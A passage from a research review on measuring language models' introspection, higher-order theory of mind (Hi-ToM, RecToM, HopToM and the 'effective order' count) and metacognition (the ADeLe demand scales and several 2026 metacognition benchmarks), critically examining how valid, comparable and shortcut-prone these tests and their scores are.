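Opus 4.1's 20% is hard to compare with another model's score from a different set-up, because the set-up can change a hit rate by more than most plausible differences between models. Rubin and colleagues found that OLMo located 89.6% of injections made at the first layer, but only 37.7% of equally strong injections made a few layers later. Kulveit (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% by adding accurate information about AI introspection to the prompt, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

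Testing every model at the same layer and strength would be unfair, because networks have different numbers of layers and an injection of the same relative size may disrupt one more than another. Lindsey instead compared models at their best settings, which is more reasonable, but the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. A tester can avoid this bias by choosing the settings with one set of concepts and scoring the model with another. Zou and colleagues did this only partly, because their final test marked new words but reused concepts that had scored well when they chose the settings.

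Small samples also make comparisons between models uncertain. With one trial for each of 50 concepts, the difference between hit rates of 20% and 10% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance. A ranking would also have to account for false alarms and for how readily each model reports having internal states.

Rankings of models by introspective ability are not convincing so far. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, did best, but among the other Claude models, scores did not closely follow capability. Singh and colleagues point out that if a high score on the two-answer test proved introspection, Llama 3.1 70B would be much better at introspection than the Claude model Lindsey tested. Researchers outside Anthropic cannot run both models under the same conditions.

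Asking where a concept was injected, rather than whether one was, is a better way to compare open models because a tendency to answer yes does not raise the score. Using tests designed to avoid that bias, Hahami, Sinha and Jain found that scores generally rose with model size, starting at or below chance for models with 1 billion parameters. A ranking based on such tests would still measure only sensitivity to artificial disturbances, and a developer could raise a model's rank by training it on the task.

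Self-prediction scores are no easier to compare. GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama 48.5%, but each was predicting its own behaviour, and a model with repetitive habits is easier to predict. Subtracting an outside predictor's accuracy helps, but the result then depends on which predictor is chosen. Either kind of score could rank models by introspection only if models with higher scores also did better on other tests of self-knowledge. The limited transfer that Binder and Thompson found gives little reason to expect this.

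## Tests of nested beliefs: Hi-ToM and its successors

Unlike introspection tests, tests of theory of mind seem to have a natural unit of measurement, because anyone can count how many beliefs a question nests inside one another.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol are in a room and can all see a marble in a basket. Carol leaves. Ben moves the marble to a box while Ann watches, and then he leaves. Ann moves the marble to a drawer and leaves. Then a cleaner comes in and puts it on a shelf.

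| Order | Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Where is the marble? | Shelf | The cleaner moved it last |
| 1 | Where does Ann think it is? | Drawer | Ann left before the cleaner came |
| 2 | Where does Ann think Ben thinks it is? | Box | Ann knows that Ben left before she moved it |
| 3 | Where does Ann think Ben thinks Carol will look? | Basket | Ann knows that Ben knows Carol left before he moved it |

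We can answer the third-order question by starting with what Ann saw, which was the marble in the basket, then the box, then the drawer. Ann knows that Ben saw it in only the first two places. Ben knows that, of those two, Carol saw it only in the basket. So Ann thinks that Ben thinks Carol will look in the basket.

### Early results from Hi-ToM and handwritten stories

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) turned stories like this into Hi-ToM, the first benchmark to test language models on third- and fourth-order questions. A program generated the stories, in which five characters enter a room, move an object between containers and leave, over one to three rounds. In half the stories, some characters also lie about where the object is. Each story has five multiple-choice questions, from order zero to order four. The prompt includes the rules to assume, such as that characters tend to trust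 a speaker who left the room later than they did.

GPT-4 did best of the four models tested, answering 59% of questions correctly. Hi-ToM also uses a stricter measure, which counts an answer only if the model got every lower-order question about the story right too. On that measure, scores fell from nearly 100% at order zero to nearly zero at order four. The measure itself causes some of this fall, as with the strict score on Humanity's First Exam. A model that got 80% of questions right at every order, with errors falling at random, would score only 33% at order four. But ordinary accuracy also fell sharply as the order rose.

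GPT-4 often seemed to answer a simpler question than the one it was given. Its fourth-order answer matched its first-order answer 60% of the time, although the correct answers to those two questions matched only 22% of the time.

*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) used seven handwritten stories about social situations. Each story came with ten true-or-false statements about what the characters think or feel and ten about plain facts. The team tested five models and collected 29,259 responses from adults in the UK, each of whom judged one statement. The researchers counted the respondent's own mental state as the first order, so their second order corresponds to Hi-ToM's first.

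| Order, counting the respondent | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 95% | 73% | 82% | 93% |
| Flan-PaLM | 100% | 95% | 79% | 77% | 71% |
| Adults | 96% | 93% | 82% | 98% | 82% |

The other three models scored between 50% and 59% overall, where guessing gives 50%.

GPT-4 scored above adults at the sixth order, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each score comes from 56 trials (14 statements under four conditions), of which GPT-4 got 52 right and adults 46. The adults' score counts a statement as right if more than half of the people who saw it judged it correctly. At the fifth order, adults did significantly better than GPT-4.

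The scores do not fall steadily either. Adults did better at the fifth order than at the fourth, and GPT-4 did better at the sixth. Street and colleagues suggest that people may switch to a different mental process at the fifth order, and that GPT-4 may have learned this pattern from human writing. A simpler explanation is that the fourth-order statements happened to be hard for other reasons, since there were only 14 statements per order.

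### A perfect score from written records

By June 2026, Hi-ToM no longer looked hard. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced RecToM, a procedure that guides an existing model through the story. The model first lists the facts after each event, such as who is in the room and where the object is. It then makes a second list for the outermost character in the question, which includes what that character could observe and keeps the last facts they knew about anything they could not. The model builds the next character's list from this second list rather than from the story, and continues in the same way for each remaining character in the chain.

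In the marble story, the full list contains four places: basket, box, drawer and shelf. Ann's list contains the first three. Ben's list is made from Ann's and contains two. Carol's is made from Ben's and contains only the basket. The third-order question is now just "Where is the marble?", answered as if Carol's list were the full list.

Lei and colleagues tested RecToM on 400 Hi-ToM questions, 80 at each order. GPT-5.4 got 78% right with step-by-step reasoning alone and 100% with RecToM. Qwen3.5-27B rose from 90.5% to 100%. The written facts mattered most. GPT-5.4's score fell to 93% when it kept only a list of the events each character had observed, without the resulting facts, but stayed at 100% when it updated the facts itself instead of leaving the routine updates to a program.

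The perfect score came from a model combined with a procedure designed for this kind of puzzle, and the procedure needs the task to specify who can observe what. The result also hasn't replicated well. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 72% for RecToM on Hi-ToM across four models. Gemini 3 Flash, which both teams tested, scored 98.5% in the original study and 67.5% in the later one.

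Faulty answer keys could explain part of this gap. Hi-ToM includes each of its 600 questions twice, with different prompts, and You and colleagues found that the two copies have different official answers for 138 questions. A method that always answers a question the same way can therefore score at most 88.5% on the full set, so Lei and colleagues' selection must have avoided these conflicts. Differences in the prompts may explain the rest.

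### Reasoning about minds or keeping records

Once RecToM has made its lists, answering the question takes no insight into people. The same method would work for documents, if Ben had copied part of Ann's notes and Carol had copied part of Ben's. A high score on a high-order question might therefore reflect careful bookkeeping rather than deep reasoning about minds.

Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, tested this by having a language model translate each story into a formal planning language. A program then worked out the situation after each event, and the model answered the question. With this help, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61% to 88% on a benchmark about household actions, where people score 82.5%. On another, about several people interacting, it rose from 42% to 89%, compared with 93.5% for people. Yi and colleagues conclude that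 models lose points on these benchmarks mainly because they track events unreliably.

That conclusion depends on what counts as bookkeeping. The program's records included who had seen each object and heard each remark, and working out who saw or heard what is arguably already reasoning about minds. Yi and colleagues also inspected 40 of the remaining errors and attributed 27 of them to faulty reasoning from a correct record. In one, a woman saw some chips and didn't take them, and the model concluded that she had been looking for chips.

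Soubki, Murzaku and colleagues (2024), in *Views Are My Own, but Also Yours*, found a similar benefit from explicit records in real conversations. GPT-4 scored 65.5% on first-order questions and 62% on third-order ones. A system that recorded each speaker's beliefs and then applied fixed rules scored 70% to 71% at every order. However, the researchers had used the same rules to produce the official answers, so the system's similar scores across orders are unsurprising.

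*Does reading words help you to read minds?* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) reports evidence against the bookkeeping explanation. The researchers asked about nested mental states and other nested relations, such as possession, in the same stories. GPT-3 answered the non-mental questions almost perfectly even at seven levels of nesting, but it matched people on the mental-state questions only up to four levels. If nesting were the only difficulty, GPT-3 should have had trouble with both kinds of question. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so newer models may not show this difference.

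The kind of mental state tested may matter more than the number of layers. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, searched eight benchmarks for simple rules that give the right answer without reasoning about minds, and found such shortcuts in four. Questions that only require tracking, such as where someone believes an object is, were especially vulnerable, while questions about intentions were much less so.

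### Counting the events behind an answer

A more basic objection, raised by You and colleagues, is that a question can name four layers of belief without requiring anyone to tell them apart. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol had all stayed until the marble went into the drawer and had then left together. The answer to the first-, second- and third-order questions would be the drawer, so someone could answer the third-order question correctly while ignoring Ben and Carol.

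They propose to count events instead of layers. Cut the chain of characters after the first name, then after the second, and so on. For each shortened chain, and for the full one, find the latest event that settles what the belief is. The effective order is the number of different events:

*r = number of different events among s₁, s₂, …, sₖ*

*k* is the number of characters in the chain, and *sⱼ* is the event that determines the nested belief formed by the first *j* characters. In the original marble story, Ann's move determines what Ann thinks, Ben's move determines what Ann thinks Ben thinks, and the opening scene determines what Ann thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks. These are three different events, so the effective order is 3. If everyone leaves together, one event determines all three beliefs, and the effective order is 1.

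By this count, only 3 of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions are fully fourth-order, and the average effective order is 2.07. You et al. also had a language model annotate the stories by Street et al. The sixth-order statements had an average effective order of 2, and no statement at any level exceeded 3. Sometimes the story stated the nested belief outright, so a reader only had to find the sentence.

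A respondent who stops partway along the chain will therefore often be right. In 85% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, the correct answer matches the answer for a shorter chain or the object's real final location. An even simpler rule is to name the place where the object was when the outermost character left. Zhong and colleagues found that this rule was right for 99% of third- and fourth-order questions, although in the marble story it gives the wrong answer, the drawer.

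The 99% may partly reflect which questions they sampled. In stories without lies, the rule gives the outermost character's own belief, and the audit by You and colleagues implies that this answer can be right for at most 89% of fourth-order questions.

Learning shortcuts can also lower a model's accuracy on other benchmarks. Zhong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ExploreToM, one of the benchmarks with shortcuts. Its accuracy on ExploreToM rose from 62% to about 95%, but its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 44% to about 35%.

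Psychologists had found the same problem in tests for people. Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is recursive "mindreading" really an exception to limitations on recursive thinking?*, examined a nine-level question about a shopping trip and found that 14 of its 16 shortened versions had the same answer as the full question. They wrote new stories in which stopping early was more likely to give a wrong answer. Accuracy at level five was 17% on the new stories and 80% on the originals. In a second study, large bonuses, unlimited time and help with a strategy raised level-five accuracy to 45%.

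### Results on questions without the shared-event shortcut

HopToM, a benchmark by You and colleagues, is built from 100 situations, each written once as a story and once as a dialogue. Each version has five questions, at orders one to five, whose effective order equals the number of characters in the chain. It also has four control questions, most with a lower effective order. Four current models answered in their own words, without extended reasoning. Twenty people answered questions about three of the stories, which they could not reread.

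| Order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92% | 62% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33% | 42.5% | 16% | 21.5% |
| Average of four models | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20% | 21.9% |
| People, from memory | 58.3% | 31.7% | 58.3% | 6.7% | 11.7% |

With extended reasoning, the models' average rose to 60.5% at the fourth order and 57.9% at the fifth, so the low scores do not show the limit of what these models can do. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the models had the text in front of them. Still, people answered 42% of the fourth-order control questions correctly but only 7% of the full fourth-order ones, which shows how much shortcuts help.

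You and colleagues examined the errors of two open models more closely. When Gemma 4 31B got a fourth-order question wrong, its answer was correct for a shorter chain 75% of the time. They then blocked the model's access to one paragraph at a time. For errors of this kind, blocking the paragraph that settled the shorter chain usually had the largest effect, while blocking the one that settled the full question had almost none. The model had evidently used evidence for the wrong perspective, and GPT-4 may have done the same on Hi-ToM in 2023.

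They also divided the work between a model and a program. The model reads the story once and records who learned of each event and who knew that those people had learned of it. The program then looks up the event that settles each belief. This raised average accuracy on the stories to 77%, compared with 55% for both step-by-step reasoning and RecToM. The method has an advantage on this benchmark because both use the same definition of which event settles a belief.

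In a further test on a subset of 90 questions, accuracy was 73% with the models' records and 100% when the researchers supplied correct ones. The remaining errors on these questions therefore came from recording who knew what about whom. This is a kind of bookkeeping, but it tracks people's knowledge of one another, so bookkeeping and reasoning about minds cannot be cleanly separated.

### When sixth order would mean more than third

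The number of levels describes a question's structure but doesn't reliably measure its difficulty. It looks like a natural scale because it starts at zero and goes up in whole numbers, and each level adds the same words, "X thinks that". Similarly, multiplication problems with more digits are usually harder, but 100 × 100 is easier than 87 × 96.

Answering sixth-order questions indicates more ability than answering third-order ones only if the sixth-order questions require all their layers, and those of Street and colleagues mostly did not. Difficulty must also rise with each order, so that those who can answer sixth-order questions can generally answer third-order ones too. Even HopToM does not show this consistently. People did better at the third order than at the second, and two of the four models did slightly better at the fifth than at the fourth. You and colleagues suspect that the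 fifth-order scores were higher because the answers lay near the start of the story, where a model might find them by luck. They also accept that effective order does not measure how much reasoning a respondent did.

Besides their depth, higher-order questions could be harder because they tend to involve more characters and longer sentences, and because they demand more memory. In *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, Valle, Massaro and colleagues (2015) tested 110 adolescents and young adults. Participants did worse from the third level up, but total scores also correlated with working memory. Control questions about facts or nested possession can help separate these causes.

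A ranking of models by order would also have to hold when the question format changes. On the HopToM stories, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 34% of all questions correctly in its own words and 92% when it chose from seven options. GPT-6 Sol rose only from 55% to 58%, so the two models switched ranks. Random guessing could not produce a gain as large as Opus's. The options may have let it eliminate wrong answers, or the open format may have hidden some of its ability.

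If all these conditions held, sixth order would rank above third, but the steps between orders could still be unequal. Wilson and colleagues calculated how many combinations of beliefs are possible in a game of hide-and-seek with two players and two hiding places. There are 4 at level one, and the number doubles with each level, reaching 64 at level five. With three players, it quadruples with each level. A respondent doesn't have to consider every combination, so these numbers don't measure difficulty directly, but they are no reason to expect each added level to demand the same amount of extra ability.

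## ADeLe: rating how much metacognition a task demands

Counting nested beliefs rates a question by its structure alone, and the count turned out to be a poor guide to difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, Nature, April 2026) describes ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method in which a rater instead judges how much of each ability a question requires. Three of its 18 scales cover metacognition, so ADeLe could in principle turn ordinary benchmark questions into a test of meta-level ability.

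### From rated questions to an ability

Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+. A written rubric describes every level and gives three sample tasks for each. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and abstraction, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes, because both can make a question harder without requiring more skill. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance of getting the question wrong by guessing, which is 75% for a question with four options.

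GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. The researchers also gave the questions to 15 language models, ranging from OpenAI's early Babbage-002 to its reasoning model o1.

A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it gets half the questions right. Hardly any question requires only one ability, so the researchers keep a question for a scale only if no other demand has a higher level. For example, a medical question with a 2 for identifying relevant information and a 5 for applied science does not count towards the first scale, because a model that fails it may simply lack the medical knowledge. The researchers then fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rates at the different levels and find the level where the curve crosses 50%.

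In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with Llama-3.1-405B and knowledge of natural science. Llama got 62% of the 3,785 questions that count towards this scale right, and its ability was 4.3. It got fewer than 40% of the 699 level 5 questions right, so it must have got roughly two thirds of the others right. If half the questions were at level 5, its average would be a little over 50%. With 500 copies of every level 5 question, its average would fall below 40%. Its ability would still be 4.3, because the curve depends on the success rate at each level and not on the number of questions there.

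The example is simpler than a real change of test, because copies of a question are exactly as hard as the original. Level 5 questions from a new benchmark could be harder for Llama than the old ones, which would change its estimated ability too. The researchers got nearly the same ability estimates from a reduced set of 6,179 questions, but they drew that set from the same 20 benchmarks. A stronger check would be to estimate each ability twice, from two separate groups of benchmarks.

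### A scale without other models

ADeLe uses a rubric, not other models' results, to rate a question's difficulty, so Llama's score of 4.3 won't change when a new model is released. A model's value on the Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, can change when other models' results are added. ADeLe's stability is an advantage because the set of models changes every few months, but its scores depend on the rubric, the rater and the benchmarks.

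Zhou and colleagues also want the levels to form a ratio scale, with a true zero and equal steps. According to the Nature supplement, a question is at level *l* if a group of 10ˡ people would have a 95% chance of including someone who gets it right. If people's answers are independent, each person's chance of success *p* follows from

*1 − (1 − p)^(10ˡ) = 0.95*

This gives about 26% at level 1, 3% at level 2 and 0.3% at level 3.

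The sample tasks do not fit these numbers. Level 2 of the critical thinking rubric includes giving change in the fewest coins, which far more than 3% of adults can do. Level 3 of another metacognition rubric includes solving a simple sudoku. Raters use the descriptions and sample tasks, not the formula, so it is safer to read the levels as a ranking. On that reading, a model with an ability of 4 on a scale is more able than one with 2, but not twice as able.

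### The three metacognition scales

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, the project's website, defines the three scales. *Identifying relevant information* is about recognising what helps to solve a task and what does not. *Critical thinking processes* is about monitoring or regulating several thought processes. *Calibrating knowns and unknowns* is about recognising the limits of one's knowledge, and comes closest to what this report has called monitoring. These are some of its sample tasks:

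| Level | Sample task |
|---|---|
| 0 | Name the usual colour of the daytime sky |
| 1 | Give the exact number of hairs Barack Obama had one morning (the right response is that nobody can know) |
| 2 | Explain how to make gold by boiling blonde hair and bronze (the right response is to refuse) |
| 3 | Solve a simple sudoku, which requires keeping track of which numbers are certain |
| 4 | For a patient with fever, fatigue and joint pain, decide which diagnoses one can rule out and which need more tests |
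| 5+ | Judge one's chance of winning a poker hand against five familiar opponents |

The critical thinking scale is broader, and much of it covers what most people would call thinking rather than metacognition. A level 1 task is to work out the date five and a half years before January 1956, and a level 3 task is to explain how a price cut can raise revenue. The descriptions clearly require thinking about one's own thinking only at the top of the scale, as when someone evaluates a study of racial discrimination in hiring while examining their own biases.

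### How the models did

Models differed most clearly in identifying relevant information. Zhou and colleagues report that models without chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that some models write before answering, generally levelled off at around level 4. Reasoning models such as o1 still had some success at higher levels, and a few had abilities above 5. Even a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, a larger reasoning model, showed this advantage.

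Ability scores above 5 should be read with caution. Only 23 questions count towards this scale at level 5, so if a model gets half of them right, the standard error of its success rate is about 10 percentage points. There are no separate levels beyond 5, and the curve there depends on assuming that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20. That assumed point carries half the total weight in the fit.

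For calibrating knowns and unknowns, the curves were steep and similar across models, with abilities at around levels 3 to 4. A steep curve means that the rating predicts success well, because models usually succeed below their ability level and fail above it. But the scale is of little use for ranking models, since most of them look alike on it. The models may know their own limits about equally well, or the questions may cover too narrow a range, since 92% of those that count towards this scale are at level 3 or 4.

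### Whether raters agree

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample of 50 questions on each scale. They then reached a consensus by the Delphi method, in which raters revise their judgements after seeing those of the group. The researchers measured agreement with an index called *r*WG:

*agreement = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance expected from random ratings)*

An index of 1 means that all raters chose the same level, and researchers usually regard 0.7 as good.

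| Scale | Five people, before consensus | Consensus and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant information | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Critical thinking processes | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Average of all 18 scales | 0.83 | 0.86 |

GPT-4o therefore agreed with the consensus about as well as people agreed with one another. Zhou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3, whose average agreement with the consensus was 0.83.

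The index is fairly lenient, though. Ratings drawn at random from all six levels have a variance of 2.92, so an index of 0.80 corresponds to a variance of 0.58. At that variance, two people's ratings typically differ by about one level, which is a lot when nearly all the useful questions are at level 3 or 4. Raters who picked at random among levels 2, 3 and 4 would get an index of 0.77.

Agreement also doesn't show that the raters were judging how much metacognition each question demands. The five people and GPT-4o might have agreed just as well if they had all rated how hard each question was instead.

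### Predicting success on new questions

A better test of the ratings is whether they predict which questions a model will get right. For each of the 15 models, the researchers trained a simple statistical forecaster on the 18 ratings and unguessability. They tested each forecaster on new questions from tasks in its training data, then on new tasks, and finally on new benchmarks.

For comparison, they trained other forecasters on less information. One used only GPT-4o's rating of the item's difficulty from 1 to 5. Another used only atypicality, volume and unguessability, which do not describe any cognitive ability. The table gives each forecaster's AUROC, averaged over the models with more weight on the more accurate models.

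| What the forecaster used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

The forecaster that used the full set of ratings did best in every case. In the preprint, a Llama model trained on the text of the questions matched it on familiar tasks, at 0.84, but fell to 0.69 on new benchmarks. Training the Llama model took 300 hours for each model whose performance it had to predict, compared with four seconds for the ratings-based forecaster. The ratings evidently contain information about difficulty that carries over to unfamiliar material.

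Microsoft's blog post about the work, *ADeLe*, describes the result as roughly 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That number appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not the share of correct forecasts. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always forecasting success would have been correct 71% of the time.

The advantage over a single difficulty rating shrinks from 0.11 on familiar tasks to 0.05 on new benchmarks, which is the case that matters most for a general scale. The ability profiles do less well than the forecasters. Zhou and colleagues tried predicting success directly from the gap between a model's abilities and a question's demands:

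*forecast = average of σ(ability − demand) across the scales*

Here *σ* is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch index. With an ability of 4.3, a demand of 3 gives 0.79 and a demand of 5 gives 0.33. The researchers added a term for unguessability and tried several kinds of average. The average with the highest AUROC (0.757) gives extra weight to a model's weak points. It does only slightly better than one difficulty rating (0.729), even though the abilities came from the same collection of questions. So good forecasts from the ratings are only weak evidence that the 18 abilities are separate and accurately measured.

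### Metacognition or general difficulty

The metacognition ratings correlate strongly with the abstraction ratings, which also correlate strongly with the logical reasoning ratings. In the preprint, two of the correlations with abstraction exceed 0.8. So when GPT-4o rates a question as requiring a lot of metacognition, it usually rates it as requiring a lot of abstract thinking too.

Zhou and colleagues reply that the overlap may come from the choice of benchmarks. Difficult exam questions tend to be difficult in several ways at once, just as tall people tend to have large feet, though height and foot size are different things. On this view, two scales are redundant only if nobody could write a question that is high on one and low on the other. Such questions seem possible. For example, a trivia question with a tempting wrong answer requires no abstraction, but it can be very hard to tell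 whether one knows the answer.

This supports the definitions better than the scores. A model's ability scores come from its results on the questions in the battery, and the filter does not separate demands that rise together. For each ability, it removes a question if another demand is rated higher than the one being measured, but keeps it if the two are equal. The counts in the supplement add up to about 50,600 uses of 16,108 questions, so each question counts towards roughly three abilities on average. Failing a hard mathematics problem rated 4 for abstraction, logic and calibration would lower a model's scores for all three.

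A 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 61.8% on the easier half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style math problems, and 13.3% on the harder half. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to a rise in reasoning demands from around level 3 to level 4. But metacognition demands also rose moderately, and the scores alone are not enough to determine how much each rise contributed.

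When the researchers merged related scales, reducing the three for metacognition to one, the forecaster's AUROC on new benchmarks hardly changed, from 0.747 to 0.745. The distinctions among the three therefore matter little for prediction.

The other result, which looks more favourable, is that calibrating knowns and unknowns was the most useful of the 19 numbers for predicting success, while critical thinking was among the least useful. This might show that knowing one's limits is important for getting questions right, but a simpler explanation is that the scale predicts success well because it is a good measure of difficulty. Judging how hard it is to know whether one knows the answer is close to judging how likely one is to get it wrong. This would also explain the steep, similar curves.

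Researchers could test this by comparing questions with the same general difficulty rating but different calibration ratings. If models still failed the high-calibration questions more often, and abstraction and logic could not explain why, the calibration scale would be measuring something the other scales do not.

### Whether success requires self-knowledge

Even a perfectly distinct scale would describe what a question demands, not what the model did to answer it. The two models in the earlier example each got 60 of 100 questions right, but only one gave useful confidence ratings. If both got the same questions right, ADeLe would assign them the same ability score for calibrating knowns and unknowns, because it uses only their right and wrong answers.

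The rubric contains tasks that would distinguish them. One level 1 sample asks the respondent to add two large numbers and judge whether the calculation went well. The respondent gets credit if that judgement is correct, even if the sum is wrong. This is a small version of the direct measures of confidence described earlier. But the battery consists of existing benchmark questions, and most of these are scored only on whether the answer is right. One question describes a ball rolling in a circle inside a cone and asks the model to choose among ten statements about the force on the ball. The human raters gave this question a 2 for calibration, and GPT-4o gave it a 4. GPT-4o also answered the question incorrectly, but the scoring did not record whether it had any doubts.

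Zhou and colleagues sometimes overlook this gap. They observe that the science test GPQA Diamond makes high demands on knowledge and calibration, and conclude that high accuracy on it indicates better confidence calibration. But a model could also reach high accuracy by knowing more science, even if it were equally sure of every answer.

Some tasks are arguably impossible without monitoring. Someone who never notices their mistakes in a long proof, for example, will probably end up with a wrong proof. The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad has metacognition demands of around level 4, and its human graders mark the argument as well as the conclusion, so success there is better evidence of monitoring than a correct multiple-choice answer. But a model might write a sound proof without making a mistake it had to catch, or it might know a similar proof from its training data. The atypicality scale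 helps identify familiar questions, but it rates how likely a question is to have appeared somewhere, not whether a particular model has memorised it.

A question's metacognitive demand may also differ between people and language models. The rubric rates a question asking for the name of Taylor Swift's maternal grandmother at level 0, because a person can tell at once whether they know it. A language model may have much more trouble telling a name it has learned from one it has made up. On AA-Omniscience, even one of the leading models gave wrong answers far more often than it declined to answer. The level 0 rating could therefore be too low for models, and human agreement about the rating would not reveal the mistake.

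A direct check would compare the calibration ability of many models with how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, controlling for overall accuracy. Another would let a model revise its answers in one condition but not the other. If metacognition helps on questions with high ratings, the chance to revise should improve scores more on those questions than on equally difficult ones with low ratings.

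## The metacognition benchmarks of 2026 and whether they measure the same thing

ADeLe tests for metacognition with questions that people wrote for other purposes. In 2026, several groups built metacognition tests from scratch, partly at the invitation of the AI research company Google DeepMind, which wanted a way to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the full range of human cognitive abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties that such a system would need, including perception, social cognition and metacognition.

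Burnell and colleagues define metacognition as a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them. Monitoring includes judging whether an answer is right, noticing errors, tracking how well one has learned something and remembering where information came from. Control includes correcting errors and choosing how to study. Knowledge, which Nelson and Narens did not treat as a separate part, covers one's limits, memory, learning and habits. Burnell and colleagues concede that this knowledge could count as ordinary world knowledge about oneself. Most of the models' self-knowledge looked like this in Blandfort and Pawar's experiment. The definition covers ten abilities, so two tests can both fit it without testing the same ability.

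### Placing models among people

Burnell and colleagues propose giving models and people the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The tasks should be private, vary in format and pass an independent audit. The people should be a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A model's score on a faculty is then the percentage of people it outperforms.

A percentile score is easier to interpret than a value on a custom scale, but equal differences in percentile don't represent equal differences in ability. If people's abilities follow a bell curve, moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile requires a gain of 0.25 standard deviations, while moving from the 90th to the 99th requires 1.04. The score also depends on how the tester combines several tasks into one faculty, which the proposal doesn't specify.

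Few existing tests of metacognition met these standards, so DeepMind held a contest on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the contest in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of metacognition and four other faculties. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April, which left little time to validate a test after writing it.

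### Five benchmarks, five kinds of task

Two of the 2026 benchmarks appeared on Kaggle around the deadline. *MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) measures how models revise their views under social pressure. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) combines five short tests of confidence and error-spotting, but Oliveira warns that it is "not a validated metacognition scale".

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) used about 250,000 trials to test whether models act on what they know about their strengths. *MetaLoop* (Petrova, Burden and Wynne) has seven tasks, which cover noticing uncertainty, acting on it and learning from feedback. FINAL Bench, made by the Korean company VIDRAFT, scores how well models correct themselves on 100 difficult tasks.

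| Benchmark | Models | People | What the model does | What sets the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDLEY-BENCH | 35 | None | Revises its views alone, then after reading other models' opinions | Formulas and three model judges |
| MIRROR | 16 | 20 | Answers, bets, skips or delegates | Answer keys that models wrote and checked |
| MetaLoop | 12 | 460 | Judges its uncertainty, acts on it and uses feedback | Not stated |
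| FINAL Bench | 9 | None reported | Answers with and without a round of self-review | Three model judges |
| Metacognitive Probe | 8 | 69 | Rates its confidence and finds errors in other people's reasoning | Answer keys and code |

Suppose a model wrongly diagnoses a patient with flu, with 90% confidence. It loses points on the Probe for its high confidence, and it fails on MIRROR if it went ahead without asking for help. It gets credit on FINAL Bench if it later finds and repairs the mistake, and on MEDLEY-BENCH if it moves its answer towards that of colleagues who disagree for good reasons. A model could easily do well on one of these benchmarks and badly on the others.

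### What the scores reward

MEDLEY-BENCH contains 130 cases in areas such as medical diagnosis and code review. The model first makes five claims about a case and states its confidence in each. It then revises this answer in two new conversations. In one, it gets the answer with a checklist for identifying its weakest claim, the best counter-argument and any contradictions. In the other, it gets the original answer with eight anonymous analyses by other models and a summary of the majority view. Abtahi and colleagues treat the difference between the two revisions as the effect of social influence.

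In a trial, five models revised 37% of their claims after a general request to review them and 96% after the checklist. The social step apparently has no checklist, so the checklist and social revisions differ in more than the presence of other opinions. The high rate also means the benchmark measures prompted reconsideration, as its makers acknowledge, and not whether a model would notice a problem unprompted.

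A model scores higher if it moves towards the majority view when that view is correct and resists it when it is wrong. Knowing the subject helps with both. But 100 of the cases deliberately have no single right answer, which also rules out using *meta-d′*. In these cases, the majority view counts as correct unless at least two of three additional models reject it. The ranking does not simply follow capability, since Claude Haiku 4.5 came first with 62.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came fifteenth with 58.5.

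FINAL Bench compares a single answer from a model with one that the model has reviewed and rewritten without outside feedback. Judges score each response on five qualities, including error recovery (25% of the score) and final correctness (20%). Review raised the average score by 14.05 points, 13.32 of which came from error recovery. The makers conclude that self-correction is the only bottleneck to AGI.

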